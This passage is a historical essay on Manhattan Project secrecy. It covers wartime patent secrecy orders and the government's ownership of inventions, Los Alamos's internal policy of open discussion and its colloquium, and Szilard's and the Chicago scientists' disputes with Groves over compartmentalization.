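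Wellerstein explains in *This Week in Nuclear History* that if Coe granted the patents, he would publish a description of a working reactor that repeatedly mentioned the danger of a catastrophic explosion. He would also give foreigners a legal claim on American reactors, including Joliot, who was living in Nazi-occupied Paris. But if the government contested the patents, it would have to argue about atomic energy in public.

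Coe found a solution in a First World War law that Congress had strengthened in 1940. It let him issue a secrecy order, which kept an application unpublished and forbade the inventor to disclose its contents. Questions of ownership and payment could then wait until he lifted the order. Bush had the French applications declared secret.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) counts more than 11,000 of these orders across all fields during the war. The government rescinded them in bulk when the war ended. A U.S. Patent Office form printed in November 1944 required the recipient to sign and return a receipt.

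### Who owned an invention

A secrecy order hid an invention but did not give the government ownership of it. The government obtained ownership through its contracts. The Manhattan District's history of its patent work, published by the Department of Energy, describes this in detail.

Under the OSRD's early "long-form" clause, a contractor could patent its staff's inventions and keep the title, while the government received a free licence for military use. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed the government to control the project through patents as far as possible. The OSRD then moved its atomic contracts to a "short-form" clause, under which a government contracting officer alone decided whether to file an application and who would own the patent. It renegotiated the older contracts and backdated the new clause to the start of each.

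Manufacturers with an established business got easier terms. A company that adapted its own pumps for an enrichment plant, for example, could keep at least a licence to use any improvement outside atomic energy. The District asked for no patent rights from firms that only sold it standard goods. At Hanford, DuPont insisted on keeping no patent rights. It also wanted a University of Chicago representative to confirm that each invention credited to a DuPont employee was his. This was probably another of the company's precautions against criticism.

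The same rules applied to individual employees. Soldiers and civil servants on the project had to assign their inventions to the government. In February 1944 the District told its officers not to admit any scientist or technician working for a contractor without an approved agreement on patent rights. Outside consultants had to sign one before they received any information. To work on the bomb, a scientist therefore had to give up his patent rights as well as pass a background check.

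### From the notebook to the safe

Robert Lavender, a retired Navy captain and attorney, ran this system. He advised Bush on patents at the OSRD and headed the Manhattan District's Patent Division, which had a central office in Washington and groups at the main sites. Few patent lawyers knew anything about the science, so the division also used "invention reporters", mostly scientists and engineers on the contractors' payrolls.

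The Los Alamos patent office opened in July 1943 under Captain Ralph Carlisle Smith. According to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006), Smith told the technical staff to record their discoveries in workbooks, because these would be the strongest evidence in court.

If a physicist designed a new switch, he or an invention reporter described it on a standard form and sent the form to Washington. Lavender's staff registered the invention, searched earlier patents and publications, and decided whether it was worth patenting. If it was, the local group drafted an application for the physicist to sign, along with a document assigning his rights to the government. The Washington office checked the application against other inventions and filed it, and the Commissioner of Patents placed it under a secrecy order. The division usually delayed recording the assignment at the Patent Office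 so that the change of ownership would not attract attention.

According to the District's history, Patent Office examiners raised objections to the project's applications, and Lavender's staff replied with about 30 amendments a month. For certain designated cases, only the head of an examining division or a chosen assistant could read the file, and the Patent Office kept the most secret ones in separate safes. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008) reports instead that nobody at the Patent Office would examine the applications. Officials in England and Canada did leave the project's applications sealed and unexamined.

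Lavender's division also checked for overlooked inventions. Scientists leaving Los Alamos had to declare that they had recorded all of theirs. A contractor could not collect its final payment until someone had gone through all its notebooks and certified that every invention had been recorded.

Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) is the main historical study of this programme. *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, his summary of his findings, describes the 2,100 cases as applications filed, but the District's history describes them as inventions approved for filing and gives a lower number of applications filed.

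| Number | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 5,600 | Inventions that Lavender's office had registered by the end of 1946 |
| 493 | Subject classes into which the office sorted them |
| 2,100 | Inventions it had approved for patent applications |
| About 1,260 | Applications it had filed in the United States |
| About 500 | Matching applications it had filed in England and Canada |
| At least 500 | Wartime patents since declassified and granted, by Wellerstein's estimate |

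These totals include more than a year of peacetime work. The application for Donald Hornig's switch for firing the implosion bomb's 32 explosive charges at the same instant went to the Patent Office in November 1945. The application for the pressure switches that armed the bomb as it fell followed in January 1946. The applications for the reactor and the calutron, however, date from late 1944.

### What the patents were for

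Nobody expected the patents to stop an enemy. As Picker (2014) points out, a country willing to attack the United States would hardly respect its patent rights.

Lavender gave a narrower reason when he testified to the Senate in early 1946. Senator Brien McMahon asked why the government needed to cover the bomb itself with patent applications. Lavender replied that he had known outside scientists and engineers would start filing their own applications as soon as the bomb went off. He wanted the government to file before they did, because the first to file has a great advantage when the Patent Office has to decide between two parties claiming the same invention.

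Losing such a case would have cost the government money but could not have stopped it from building bombs. Newman and Miller note that under existing law an inventor could not refuse the government the use of his invention, and a court set the royalty. Fear of private claims therefore explains why the government wanted some patents, but not why it tried to own the whole field.

The government's wish to control the industry after the war explains this better. In 1942 no law governed who could build a reactor or enrich uranium. A patent owner can refuse to license an invention, so a government that owned all the important patents could have decided which companies entered the new industry. After Hiroshima, Stimson announced that everyone engaged in the work had to assign their inventions to their governments, which held the rights "in a fiduciary sense" until they could settle the matter. The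 District expected the applications in England and Canada to serve a similar purpose by giving it something to trade with foreign inventors who held rights in the United States.

Wellerstein concludes in *Patenting the bomb* that patents now look inadequate for controlling nuclear weapons, but mattered to the project's leaders because the bomb was new and almost unregulated. The plan was a sensible enough temporary measure against American companies, but it could not constrain a foreign government with its own scientists and uranium.

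### Inventions made before the project

The contracts covered work the government had paid for. Some of the most important ideas were older, and their inventors had a much stronger claim to them.

Szilard had filed a British patent application on the chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew that uranium could split. Wellerstein warns against calling this a patent on the atomic bomb, since Szilard did not know whether any material would sustain such a reaction. By 1942, Szilard had worked with Fermi on a reactor. On 4 December, two days after the Chicago reactor first ran, a military administrator asked Szilard to file a patent application on the chain reaction. Szilard first wanted to know how the government would treat inventions that he and his colleagues had disclosed before it began paying for their work. Compton referred him to Lavender.

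Accounts differ on what Szilard wanted. WVIA describes the dispute as being about money, while Wellerstein writes that Szilard hoped his patent rights would give him more say in how the project was run. Turchetti, drawing on a biography of Szilard, reports that Szilard asked only for his expenses and the customary one-dollar fee, but insisted that the chain-reaction patent was worth much more. He may have wanted to keep the larger claim as a bargaining tool.

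Groves, who was already quarrelling with Szilard over how the project was run, told him to sign over his rights or leave. Szilard signed because he thought he would have even less influence from outside. The government applied for the main reactor patent in December 1944, naming Fermi and Szilard as the inventors, and the Patent Office granted it in 1955.

Groves had a legitimate reason to stop one scientist from using a patent to influence policy. But he was also using Szilard's place on the project to obtain work the government had not paid for. Secrecy made it hard for an inventor in this position to get a fair hearing. Lavender told the Senate that an inventor who refused the government's offer could sue, but could not obtain the facts about secret equipment he needed to prove his case.

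In the 1930s, Fermi's group in Rome had patented a method of slowing neutrons, which his reactor later relied on. The group included Emilio Segrè, who was also at Los Alamos. Gabriello Giannini, the businessman who handled the patent for them, did not know about the reactor. Fermi and Segrè believed they were obliged to tell him why the patent had become so valuable, but doing so would have broken the Espionage Act. They asked the government's lawyers for written instructions, and in July 1944 they met Lavender and Smith without reaching a settlement. After the war, Bush and Giannini agreed on about $900,000, but the government did not pay until 1953, when the inventors' side received $300,000.

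The inventors, Bush and the regents of the University of California all wanted the rights to the plutonium patents, although only a couple of the regents had any idea what the patents covered. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of the basic chemistry before it had an OSRD contract. The dispute annoyed Bush so much that he left a cross-reference in his files, under patent rights assigned to the university, that read "See: Dictator." In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission settled the matter by awarding each inventor $100,000.

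### All the secrets in one office

The Patent Division tried to follow the need-to-know rule by giving each local group only the information it needed for its own kind of invention. At Oak Ridge, the group's head and perhaps one other attorney had clearance for more than one phase of the work. The most sensitive inventions, known as "super" secret cases, went only to the group's head, one assistant, and three senior people in Washington.

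The central office could not divide its work as neatly. Someone had to compare reports from different sites to find out whether, for example, chemists at Chicago and Berkeley had reported the same invention. The office identified 89 such conflicts. It held copies of all the formal technical reports that contractors sent to the District, and it kept records of which outsiders had visited a site and what they had discussed there. It also had a master chart of the main processes "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb".

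Parsons had objected to Cartmill's story because it collected public facts in one place. Lavender's office collected the project's secret facts in one place, and its patent applications described them without the code names that protected other documents. A spy in that office could have learned about more parts of the project than most of its scientists knew about.

Lavender could not have solved this by keeping the applications vague, because a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to build it. In 1959 an American court finally rejected the French reactor patents for failing that test. Removing detail from the government's applications would have made them safer to store, but it could also have made them worthless as patents.

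A smaller risk was that the secrecy orders would reveal which subjects were sensitive, since an outsider who applied for a related patent received a notice that the government had made it secret. Some people worried that spies would file applications to find out what the Americans were working on, but according to WVIA, apparently none did. The spy Klaus Fuchs didn't need to, because he worked on the project and was a named inventor on a 1944 application for separating uranium by diffusion.

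Lavender assured the senators in 1946 that very few people knew what the applications contained, but McMahon was not satisfied. Newman and Miller ridiculed the military's "devoted adherence to the ritualism of patent procedures", but they were hardly neutral, since Newman had been counsel to McMahon's committee. The Atomic Energy Act, passed that year, made much of Lavender's work unnecessary. It banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their fuel, and cancelled existing ones with compensation.

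The applications stayed in the Patent Office, and officials released them as their subjects were declassified. In September 1945, James Brusie applied to patent a method for measuring how far a fluorine gas had corroded nickel, probably for the gas plant at Oak Ridge. The patent was granted in July 2004, after he had died.

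## How did Los Alamos come to discuss its work openly inside the fence?

Lavender's staff saw more of the project than the need-to-know rule normally allowed because they could not have sorted the patents otherwise. The scientists at Los Alamos also got an exception, by refusing to come without one.

Groves at first planned a military laboratory whose scientists would serve as Army officers. Oppenheimer was willing to accept a commission. He was alone in this among his advisers and the colleagues he hoped to recruit, according to *Robert Oppenheimer*, an edition of his letters (Smith and Weiner, 1980).

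At the end of January 1943, Isidor Rabi, the associate director of a large radar laboratory at MIT, drew up a list of conditions. Three other physicists, Robert Bacher, Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan, agreed with him. They wanted a civilian laboratory because they expected a mixed staff of officers and civilians to quarrel, and because scientists under military command would have to obey orders even on scientific questions. They also wanted the laboratory to decide which security measures it needed and the military only to carry them out. The other two conditions were faster purchasing and priority in hiring.

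Oppenheimer had tried to persuade them that the Army would not interfere with the science, but he fully agreed with them about security. On 1 February he warned Conant that "the solidarity of physicists" was so strong that a refusal would cost him the MIT men and perhaps others who had already agreed to come. He also tried to have the laboratory moved from the Army to the OSRD, but told Rabi afterwards that he "did not get to first base".

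The Army offered a compromise on 25 February. Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, promised that the laboratory would be civilian while it did research. Its scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers once dangerous large-scale experiments began, no earlier than January 1944, but nobody who had come as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer could show the letter to people he was trying to hire.

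Rabi stayed at MIT and came only as a consultant. Bacher joined, but his acceptance letter included his resignation, effective the day the Army took over. The Army never did, and Bacher later said he believed Groves had never raised the matter again.

### Free talk in exchange for isolation

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had worked under compartmentalization in other war research and thought it did harm, according to the laboratory's official history, written in 1946 by David Hawkins, a philosopher who handled security for its civilian staff. The laboratory's physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems that nobody could foresee, so nobody could list in advance what each of them needed to know. Los Alamos therefore let its scientists talk freely inside the laboratory and restricted their contact with the outside world more severely than usual.

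Hawkins writes that this policy made an isolated site necessary. But the Army chose Los Alamos in November 1942, before Rabi drew up his conditions. The Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Atomic Archive) gives secrecy and safety as the main considerations in choosing the site. Hawkins adds that the scientists' views only strengthened the military's existing arguments for isolation. Groves therefore gave up some control over conversation in return for isolation, which he largely wanted anyway.

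Groves also gave up some control over security. Under the February letter, Oppenheimer was responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, and the guards enforced the precautions he considered necessary. An intelligence officer advised him but could not restrict what the scientists discussed with each other.

### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse research laboratories, came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy and left within weeks, but while there he helped spread information among the staff. Most of the scientists who gathered in April 1943 knew only part of the project, so the theorist Robert Serber gave them a course of lectures on what was known about the bomb. Condon wrote up the lectures as the *Los Alamos Primer*, which later recruits used as an introduction.

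Condon resigned on 26 April. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, quotes his complaint that compartmentalization left Oppenheimer trying to do the job "with three hands tied behind your back". Condon objected to the barriers between Los Alamos and the project's other sites, which remained despite the freedom to talk inside the laboratory. He thought these barriers would prevent the sites from coordinating their work.

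*Edward Condon* (Weiner, 1968) records a longer list of reasons, which Condon gave twenty-five years later. He remembered shortages of water and power, and delays because the laboratory could reach its suppliers only through an office in Los Angeles. He disliked the plan to commission the scientists, and Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work. He also understood from Groves that anyone who moved inside the fence would have to stay until six months after the war, and there was no high school for his daughter. He thought he had made his decision because of the combination rather than any single reason.

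The April letter is better evidence of what angered him at the time, but his next job suggests that secrecy alone would not have made him leave. By September he was working in Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, which was also very secretive but did not require anyone to live on a remote Army post.

### Who could read what

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the rules for sharing information, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or make it easier to maintain security. A group leader could give someone access to specific information. A division leader, one level higher, could give general access to anyone with the proper clearance by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who could see all or part of the secret documents.

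This was still a kind of need-to-know rule, but much looser than the District's, because the only test was whether the information would help. The person who decided was usually a scientist who understood the request, and he did not have to refer it to Groves or the district engineer.

Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking but did not otherwise regulate conversation, probably for practical reasons. A librarian can record who has read a report, but nobody can record every conversation among people who live and work together on one mesa. He also could not have limited conversation to useful subjects without knowing beforehand which ones would turn out to be useful.

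The scientists were careless with documents. Night patrols confiscated about thirty a week that people had failed to lock away. The Department of Energy describes most of these lapses as minor. But even after Groves had stopped pressing for military control, Oppenheimer worried that the lapses might give the military a reason to take over security in the laboratory.

### The colloquium

The laboratory's leaders shared information in two regular meetings. A Governing Board of division leaders and senior administrators reviewed the whole programme, and a Coordinating Council kept about fifty group leaders informed. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, suggested a weekly colloquium that would include the rest of the scientific staff. It began in May 1943, with Edward Teller in charge.

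In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Haskell Sheinberg, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, describes a typical session. Speakers from the various groups explained what they were working on, how far they had got and what was holding them up, then asked who could help.

Groves objected that the colloquium was a major security hazard and involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and that people who understood the work would better understand the need for secrecy.

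They compromised by admitting staff members and excluding technicians and other employees. Staff members were people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, whom the laboratory presumed able to contribute to a general discussion or learn from it. This kept the numbers down, though Hawkins acknowledges that the excluded technicians often had considerable skill. Because the rule was based on education rather than trustworthiness, it could not keep out a spy with a degree.

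Hawkins and the scientists disagreed about the colloquium's value. Hawkins thought it was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on narrowly technical grounds. He considered it less a source of information than a way to maintain "the sense of common effort and responsibility". Oppenheimer did use it for morale. In July 1943 he read out a letter of encouragement from President Roosevelt, which Seidel says the Governing Board had requested through Bush.

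Ben Diven, another wartime staff member, recalled that people with no connection to a problem very often came up with an important idea for solving it. Bethe said much the same at Oppenheimer's memorial service in 1967, although he was describing all the laboratory's regular meetings. Hawkins wrote within a year of the events and had the laboratory's records, while the others relied on memory, and Bethe was speaking in tribute to Oppenheimer. But Diven and Bethe had worked on the physics and could have noticed help that was never recorded. None of these recollections includes a specific problem that the colloquium solved.

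### What stayed closed

Even in the colloquium, Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Metallurgical Laboratory. Speakers also tended to avoid subjects that had little scientific interest but would have been valuable to an enemy, or to discuss them without figures.

Only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when large amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would be ready. In the summer of 1943, these estimates were so vague and contradictory that the Governing Board said it could not plan the work. The Board asked to station someone permanently at Oak Ridge. In November, Oppenheimer got permission to visit the plants there. The problem eased when material began to arrive the following spring.

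The Army officers who ran the town mostly did not know what the laboratory was doing. The University of California held the contract for the laboratory but had almost no say in its policy, because security rules kept university officials out of the discussions.

The bomb designers also needed information on guns, explosives and armour from military research groups that were not supposed to know Los Alamos existed. To get it, they used blind addresses, a Denver telephone number and NDRC identity cards, and Richard Tolman's office obtained reports for them.

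### The price of free talk

A woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high, topped with barbed wire, surrounded the main technical area. It had an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the whole community, and military police guarded the entrances to both. Residents needed a pass even to reach their homes.

The rules on travel were the most unpopular. Staff could not leave a small local area or have contact with acquaintances outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Most accepted this as part of the policy of isolation, and a small group wanted it stricter, but nobody liked the definition of an emergency. Hawkins says the restrictions ended in autumn 1944, but the Department of Energy says they were only relaxed, and that residents could visit the surrounding area but not Santa Fe or Albuquerque.

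Soon after the laboratory opened, residents suspected that someone was secretly reading their letters, and some produced evidence of varying quality. Oppenheimer complained to Groves, whose investigation found no censorship. Many of the staff then asked for official mail censorship, which would at least be open, and it started in December 1943. The security office also monitored some long-distance telephone calls and checked all telegrams.

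Oppenheimer had to restrict people's behaviour in public. When some of his colleagues kept speaking German or Italian, he asked seven distinguished physicists and their families to use only English where outsiders might hear them. In July 1943 Groves asked Oppenheimer himself not to fly, and not to drive more than a few miles without an armed guard.

Isolation also made it harder to staff Los Alamos. The laboratory badly needed young scientists, but security rules prevented it from sending recruiters to universities. Housing was short throughout the war because the planners had expected a small community of researchers, but the site became a large industrial laboratory.

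### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The historian David Kaiser says in the Nuclear Museum's programme that Oppenheimer and many of his colleagues thought the project could not succeed without something like the colloquium. The laboratory's worst technical crisis is a good test of this belief, because it forced physicists, chemists and weapon designers to change their plans together.

The crisis was that the plutonium gun would have failed through predetonation. A stray neutron would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together.

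The physicists had expected impurities to cause most of the stray neutrons. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which can knock neutrons out of light elements such as beryllium. In a letter from late 1942, which Smith and Weiner reprint, Oppenheimer set limits on these impurities. He calculated, for example, that 20 parts per million of aluminium would create a 5 percent chance of predetonation. In the spring of 1943, a committee reviewing the laboratory's plans estimated that purifying the plutonium would take another thirty chemists and technicians.

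Purification could not remove the other source of neutrons, spontaneous fission, in which some heavy nuclei split without being hit by anything. In the spring of 1943 at Berkeley, Emilio Segrè's group began measuring how often this happened. The only plutonium then available came in tiny amounts from cyclotrons. A year later, the group tested the first samples from the Oak Ridge reactor and found a much higher rate.

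The cause was plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron. It undergoes spontaneous fission far more often than plutonium-239. Hanford's plutonium would contain even more of it, and separating the two isotopes would have required another enormous plant. In July 1944 the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun. The uranium gun still looked sound, but Oak Ridge was producing uranium-235 slowly, so they needed implosion to use Hanford's plutonium.

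Segrè's measurements did not depend much on free discussion. A small group of specialists could have made them in a closed laboratory, as long as someone sent them the plutonium. But they also had to understand why the result mattered, and Serber's lectures had covered predetonation at the start. The result then had to reach the people designing the gun and purifying the plutonium. The Governing Board could pass it on, since it regularly used new nuclear measurements to set requirements for the other divisions. This crossed divisional lines, but the board had only about ten members and could have done it without a colloquium.

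Openness probably helped keep implosion available as an alternative to the gun design. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer argued for implosion at the planning conferences of April 1943, when most of his colleagues preferred the gun, and Oppenheimer let him start a small research programme. If Neddermeyer had known only about his own assignment, he might not have understood the problem well enough to suggest another solution.

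Much of the knowledge needed to make implosion work came from outside experts. Hawkins writes that the laboratory had mostly hired nuclear physicists, who had little experience with how materials flow under explosive pressure. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant who had studied explosive charges, argued in late 1943 for a faster and more violent implosion. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor pointed out that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them becomes unstable, and this instability affected the bomb's design. James Tuck, a member of the British mission, proposed using explosive lenses to shape the blast so it would squeeze the core evenly.

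Discussion helped the visitors use this expertise, because people could show them the whole problem, but more discussion among nuclear physicists could not have replaced the expertise itself. Niels Bohr, for example, joined the debate over other ways to assemble the bomb, which confirmed that implosion was the best choice. He also helped design the initiator, the device that supplies neutrons at the right moment.

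The rapid change of direction after July 1944 depended on Oppenheimer's authority. In August he reorganised the laboratory around implosion, moving people from other work into two new divisions, one for the physics of the weapon under Bacher and one for explosives under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. He also needed many more staff, and the laboratory's workforce doubled about every nine months. The Army could assign drafted young scientists and technicians to Los Alamos in uniform. Groves could find the money, materials and soldiers because the president had given the project the highest priority.

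Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, a year after its leaders abandoned the plutonium gun. *Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson et al., 1993) emphasises teamwork between disciplines, but also the laboratory's strong focus on its goal, its engineering methods and its reliance on trial and error to meet wartime deadlines. A compartmentalised laboratory with the same money, staff and consultants might still have built the bomb. But the people Oppenheimer moved to implosion would probably have taken longer to become useful, because they would have started out knowing much less about the problem.

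## Why did the Chicago scientists fight the rules?

The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were already at work when the Army arrived, and they lost authority and access to information that they were used to having. Those who went to Los Alamos had bargained over the rules before they moved there.

At first the Chicago laboratory was responsible for most of the research, and other groups handled only isotope separation. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the laboratory's staff had to find out whether a chain reaction would work, whether it would yield plutonium in quantity, and whether chemists could separate that plutonium from the uranium. They also hoped to supply data for designing a bomb. By the middle of 1943, Oppenheimer had moved the bomb work to Los Alamos, DuPont was building the plutonium plant, and the interchange agreement barred Chicago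 from discussing weapons with Los Alamos.

Szilard's quarrel with the people running the project began before the Chicago laboratory existed. Szilard (1944) set out his complaints in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a talk, and dated the trouble to June 1940. That month, the chemist Harold Urey chaired a committee of scientists to advise the government on uranium. It met once before officials dissolved it, fearing that Congress might object to spending money on the advice of recent immigrants. The Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner was so discouraged that he left uranium work for about six months. In November 1940, new contracts with Columbia University specified that Fermi and Szilard were not to learn about a Navy project to separate isotopes in a centrifuge, although Szilard had been discussing centrifuges with Urey earlier that year.

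### October 1942

Relations were bad before Groves first came to Chicago. In September 1942 a committee of the OSRD moved a planned experimental reactor from the Chicago area to Tennessee, and Szilard wrote that the laboratory came close to "an open revolt".

Groves arrived on 5 October and met Compton and about fifteen of his senior men. In passages from his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success than to try to arrive* (2025), he recalled asking how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. He felt like a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

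He also wanted the laboratory to stop studying so many ways of cooling a large reactor. It was working on helium, air, water and heavy water. Groves and Compton discussed the choice with Szilard and settled on helium by the end of the afternoon. Within about three months the project's engineers had run into trouble with gas cooling, and DuPont changed to water.

Szilard's version of this episode is more bitter. He wrote that a directive of September 1942 had required the laboratory to drop any cooling system that could not deliver plutonium by the spring of 1944. Wigner, who favoured water, had one engineer to help him. According to Szilard, DuPont would have had no water-cooled design to turn to if the scientists had obeyed the directive. Groves and Szilard disliked each other, so their agreement is good evidence that helium was the wrong first choice. But secrecy did not cause this mistake,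 since Wigner and Szilard were both present the day Groves chose helium.

Three weeks later Compton decided he could not run the laboratory with Szilard in it. The only detailed account is Szilard's *Aide Memoir* (1942), which he wrote from memory at the end of that week. On 26 October Compton told Szilard that his presence made it hard to organise the physicists' work with the engineers, and asked him to leave within 48 hours. Compton suggested he might go to Columbia on an adequate salary, and Szilard replied that this would be a sort of pension. On 28 October Compton offered him a separate group at another Chicago institute to develop his favourite reactor, cooled by liquid bismuth. Szilard called this exile and refused.

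On the same day, Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General for the Secretary of War to sign. In it he described Szilard as "an enemy alien" and asked for his internment "for the duration of the war", but did not accuse him of any offence. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) prints the text from the District's files. Compton had worried that Szilard might leave the project with everything he knew, and Groves wrote the letter in response to that risk.

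The letter was never sent, which the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* credits to a hasty telegram from Compton. Compton then reached an agreement with Szilard that let him stay. Groves never thought Szilard was indispensable, but the following summer he cleared Oppenheimer despite a worrying file because he thought the project could not do without him.

### Was Szilard a security risk?

Counterintelligence agents followed Szilard at various times during the war, including on a 1943 trip to Washington. Gene Dannen, who has collected documents on Szilard's life, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that they also searched his rooms without warrants and monitored his mail and telephone calls. Szilard seems to have noticed some of the agents. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that Szilard liked to tell how he would shake them off, then greet them and invite them for hot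 coffee.

In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard because it had produced nothing. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", since one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. The same was true of anyone else who knew as much as Szilard, and by this reasoning no amount of innocent behaviour could have cleared him.

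Groves was still looking for evidence against Szilard two years later. On 4 July 1945 he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, asking what Szilard had said when they met in Washington in May 1943. Dannen (1995) prints the letter and the reply in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, and explains that Groves could have used the Espionage Act if Szilard had mentioned anything secret. Cherwell answered that Szilard had complained about compartmentalization and worried about an arms race. But when Cherwell asked about a technical point that came out of their earlier work at Oxford, Szilard said he was not free to discuss it. Cherwell thought Szilard's security was "good to the point of brusqueness".

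A memo that Groves had drawn up in June 1945 called Szilard "untrustworthy and uncooperative" and claimed he had little to do with starting the project. Szilard had helped start it with Einstein's letter, and six months before the memo, the government's patent lawyers had named him as co-inventor of the reactor. The memo also claimed that Groves kept him on the payroll "solely for security reasons". Bush had recommended keeping physicists under control in this way, so the motive is plausible. But Dannen points out that Groves had also told Szilard to give up his patent rights or leave, which he would hardly have done if his only aim was to keep him on the payroll.

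The documents support describing Szilard as uncooperative. He resisted his superiors, went around them to reach presidents, and approved of colleagues who ignored directives. Groves's agents watched him for years and found no sign that he had given secrets to anyone.

### What Compton and Szilard asked for

Szilard was the loudest critic in Chicago but not the only one. In December 1942, less than two months after trying to move him out, Compton told the OSRD's uranium committee that too little information was passing between the project's scientists and that this was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he proposed exempting more of the project's senior people from compartmentalization.

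Compton wanted to keep the restrictions for most people but let a larger group of senior scientists learn about work elsewhere in the project. More people could then have recognised when a result in one place mattered in another. The interchange agreement he negotiated six months later was much narrower, because even the people it named had to avoid certain subjects.

Besides access, Szilard wanted a permanent board of experts that scientists could appeal to. He also wanted at least 10 percent of their work to be free from directives so that they could develop alternatives in case the official choice failed. Finally, he wanted scientists from all the sites to discuss decisions together and put their collective opinion on record. He acknowledged that such a group could not work while compartmentalization lasted.

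Szilard's notes contain several grievances, but he emphasized lost time most. He blamed the barriers between research groups for an early failure to see that a small uranium bomb was possible, and later estimated the delay at eighteen months. He also described what people in Chicago called the "question-answer game". DuPont might ask the scientists for a safe distance between two reactors. Knowing nothing else about the plan, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. DuPont would then have to build roads and railways to cover that distance, and could truthfully say that the Chicago scientists had recommended it. Szilard thought that if the scientists had seen the whole design, they would have suggested a compromise between safety, labour and time.

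This is a persuasive criticism of telling experts only the question they need to answer. A correct answer can still lead to a bad decision, because the expert does not know what consequences it will have.

The Chicago scientists had a separate complaint about losing control to DuPont and the Army, which secrecy only partly explains. Before DuPont signed its contract, its engineers spent half an hour in Chicago on the water and bismuth systems combined. After it adopted Wigner's design, the company politely refused an offer to send Fermi to its Wilmington headquarters and declined to have Wigner's group there. The Chicago scientists received the blueprints but said they could not tell from them whether the plant would work. A company that wanted to run its own engineering could have done all this without security rules.

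Secrecy did matter when the scientists wanted to work with a different company. Urey's group believed it had a way of making heavy water that needed a third or a quarter as much coal as DuPont's, and asked to discuss it with another chemical firm. Officials refused, saying that secrecy required keeping other firms out of the field. DuPont was also advising the government on which methods to develop, so the rule protected the company from competition as well as protecting a secret. Szilard does not show that DuPont used the rule for that purpose.

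By early 1944, according to Szilard, the staff no longer felt responsible for the project's success. He wrote that one could almost plot their morale by counting the lights burning in their offices after dinner, and that "at present the lights are out". James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had resigned as head of the chemistry division. Szilard blamed the resignation mainly on directives from people who did not understand the work.

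Szilard's notes state Chicago's case most fully, but he was arguing for his own side. One of the neglected reactors was his own bismuth design, which he had been promoting since 1940. He repeatedly claimed that the scientists were almost unanimous, but this is hard to check because, as he complained, nobody had recorded their opinions. He also gave the Hanford reactors little more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, but they went on to make the plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb.

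His argument that the barriers did not improve security was also too confident. He wrote that no scientist in history had betrayed the government he worked for in wartime, and that senior men who had known each other for twenty years would not begin now. Two months later the FBI uncovered a Soviet agent who had been getting information from employees of his own laboratory.

### Groves's case against Chicago

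Groves thought the scientists had misunderstood what the project was for. Goldberg notes that Groves saw their work as one component among many. In his memoir, Groves wrote that the need-to-know rule reminded everyone that they were there to make a specific product, and not "to enable individuals to satisfy their curiosity". After the war he told an interviewer that Szilard was the kind of man any employer would have fired as a troublemaker.

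Hanford's success supports Groves on the main point, that an industrial company could build the plant without letting the physicists supervise it. But the company used a design that Wigner's group had worked on with little official support, so Groves also benefited from the physicists' independence, which he distrusted.

Franck took a position between the two. In September 1945 he told a conference in Chicago that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and that "in all honesty, we have to admit that they had to be", but he added that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. His view carries some weight because he had resigned from his post under these rules and still thought them necessary.

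### The protest of 1945

By 1944 the Chicago scientists had solved most of their main problems and had time to think about what would happen after the war. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones organised seminars anyway. One of them, the physicist John Simpson, later recalled that security rules had kept him from knowing that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions.

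Szilard, who later opposed using the bomb, urged Bush in January 1944 to speed up the work. He argued that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not understand its power or accept the sacrifices that peace would require. By March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he was more worried about an arms race, and he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on international control. Einstein wrote a letter to help him get an appointment with the president. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk.

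Szilard then tried to reach Truman, whose staff sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard later said that Byrnes thought possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

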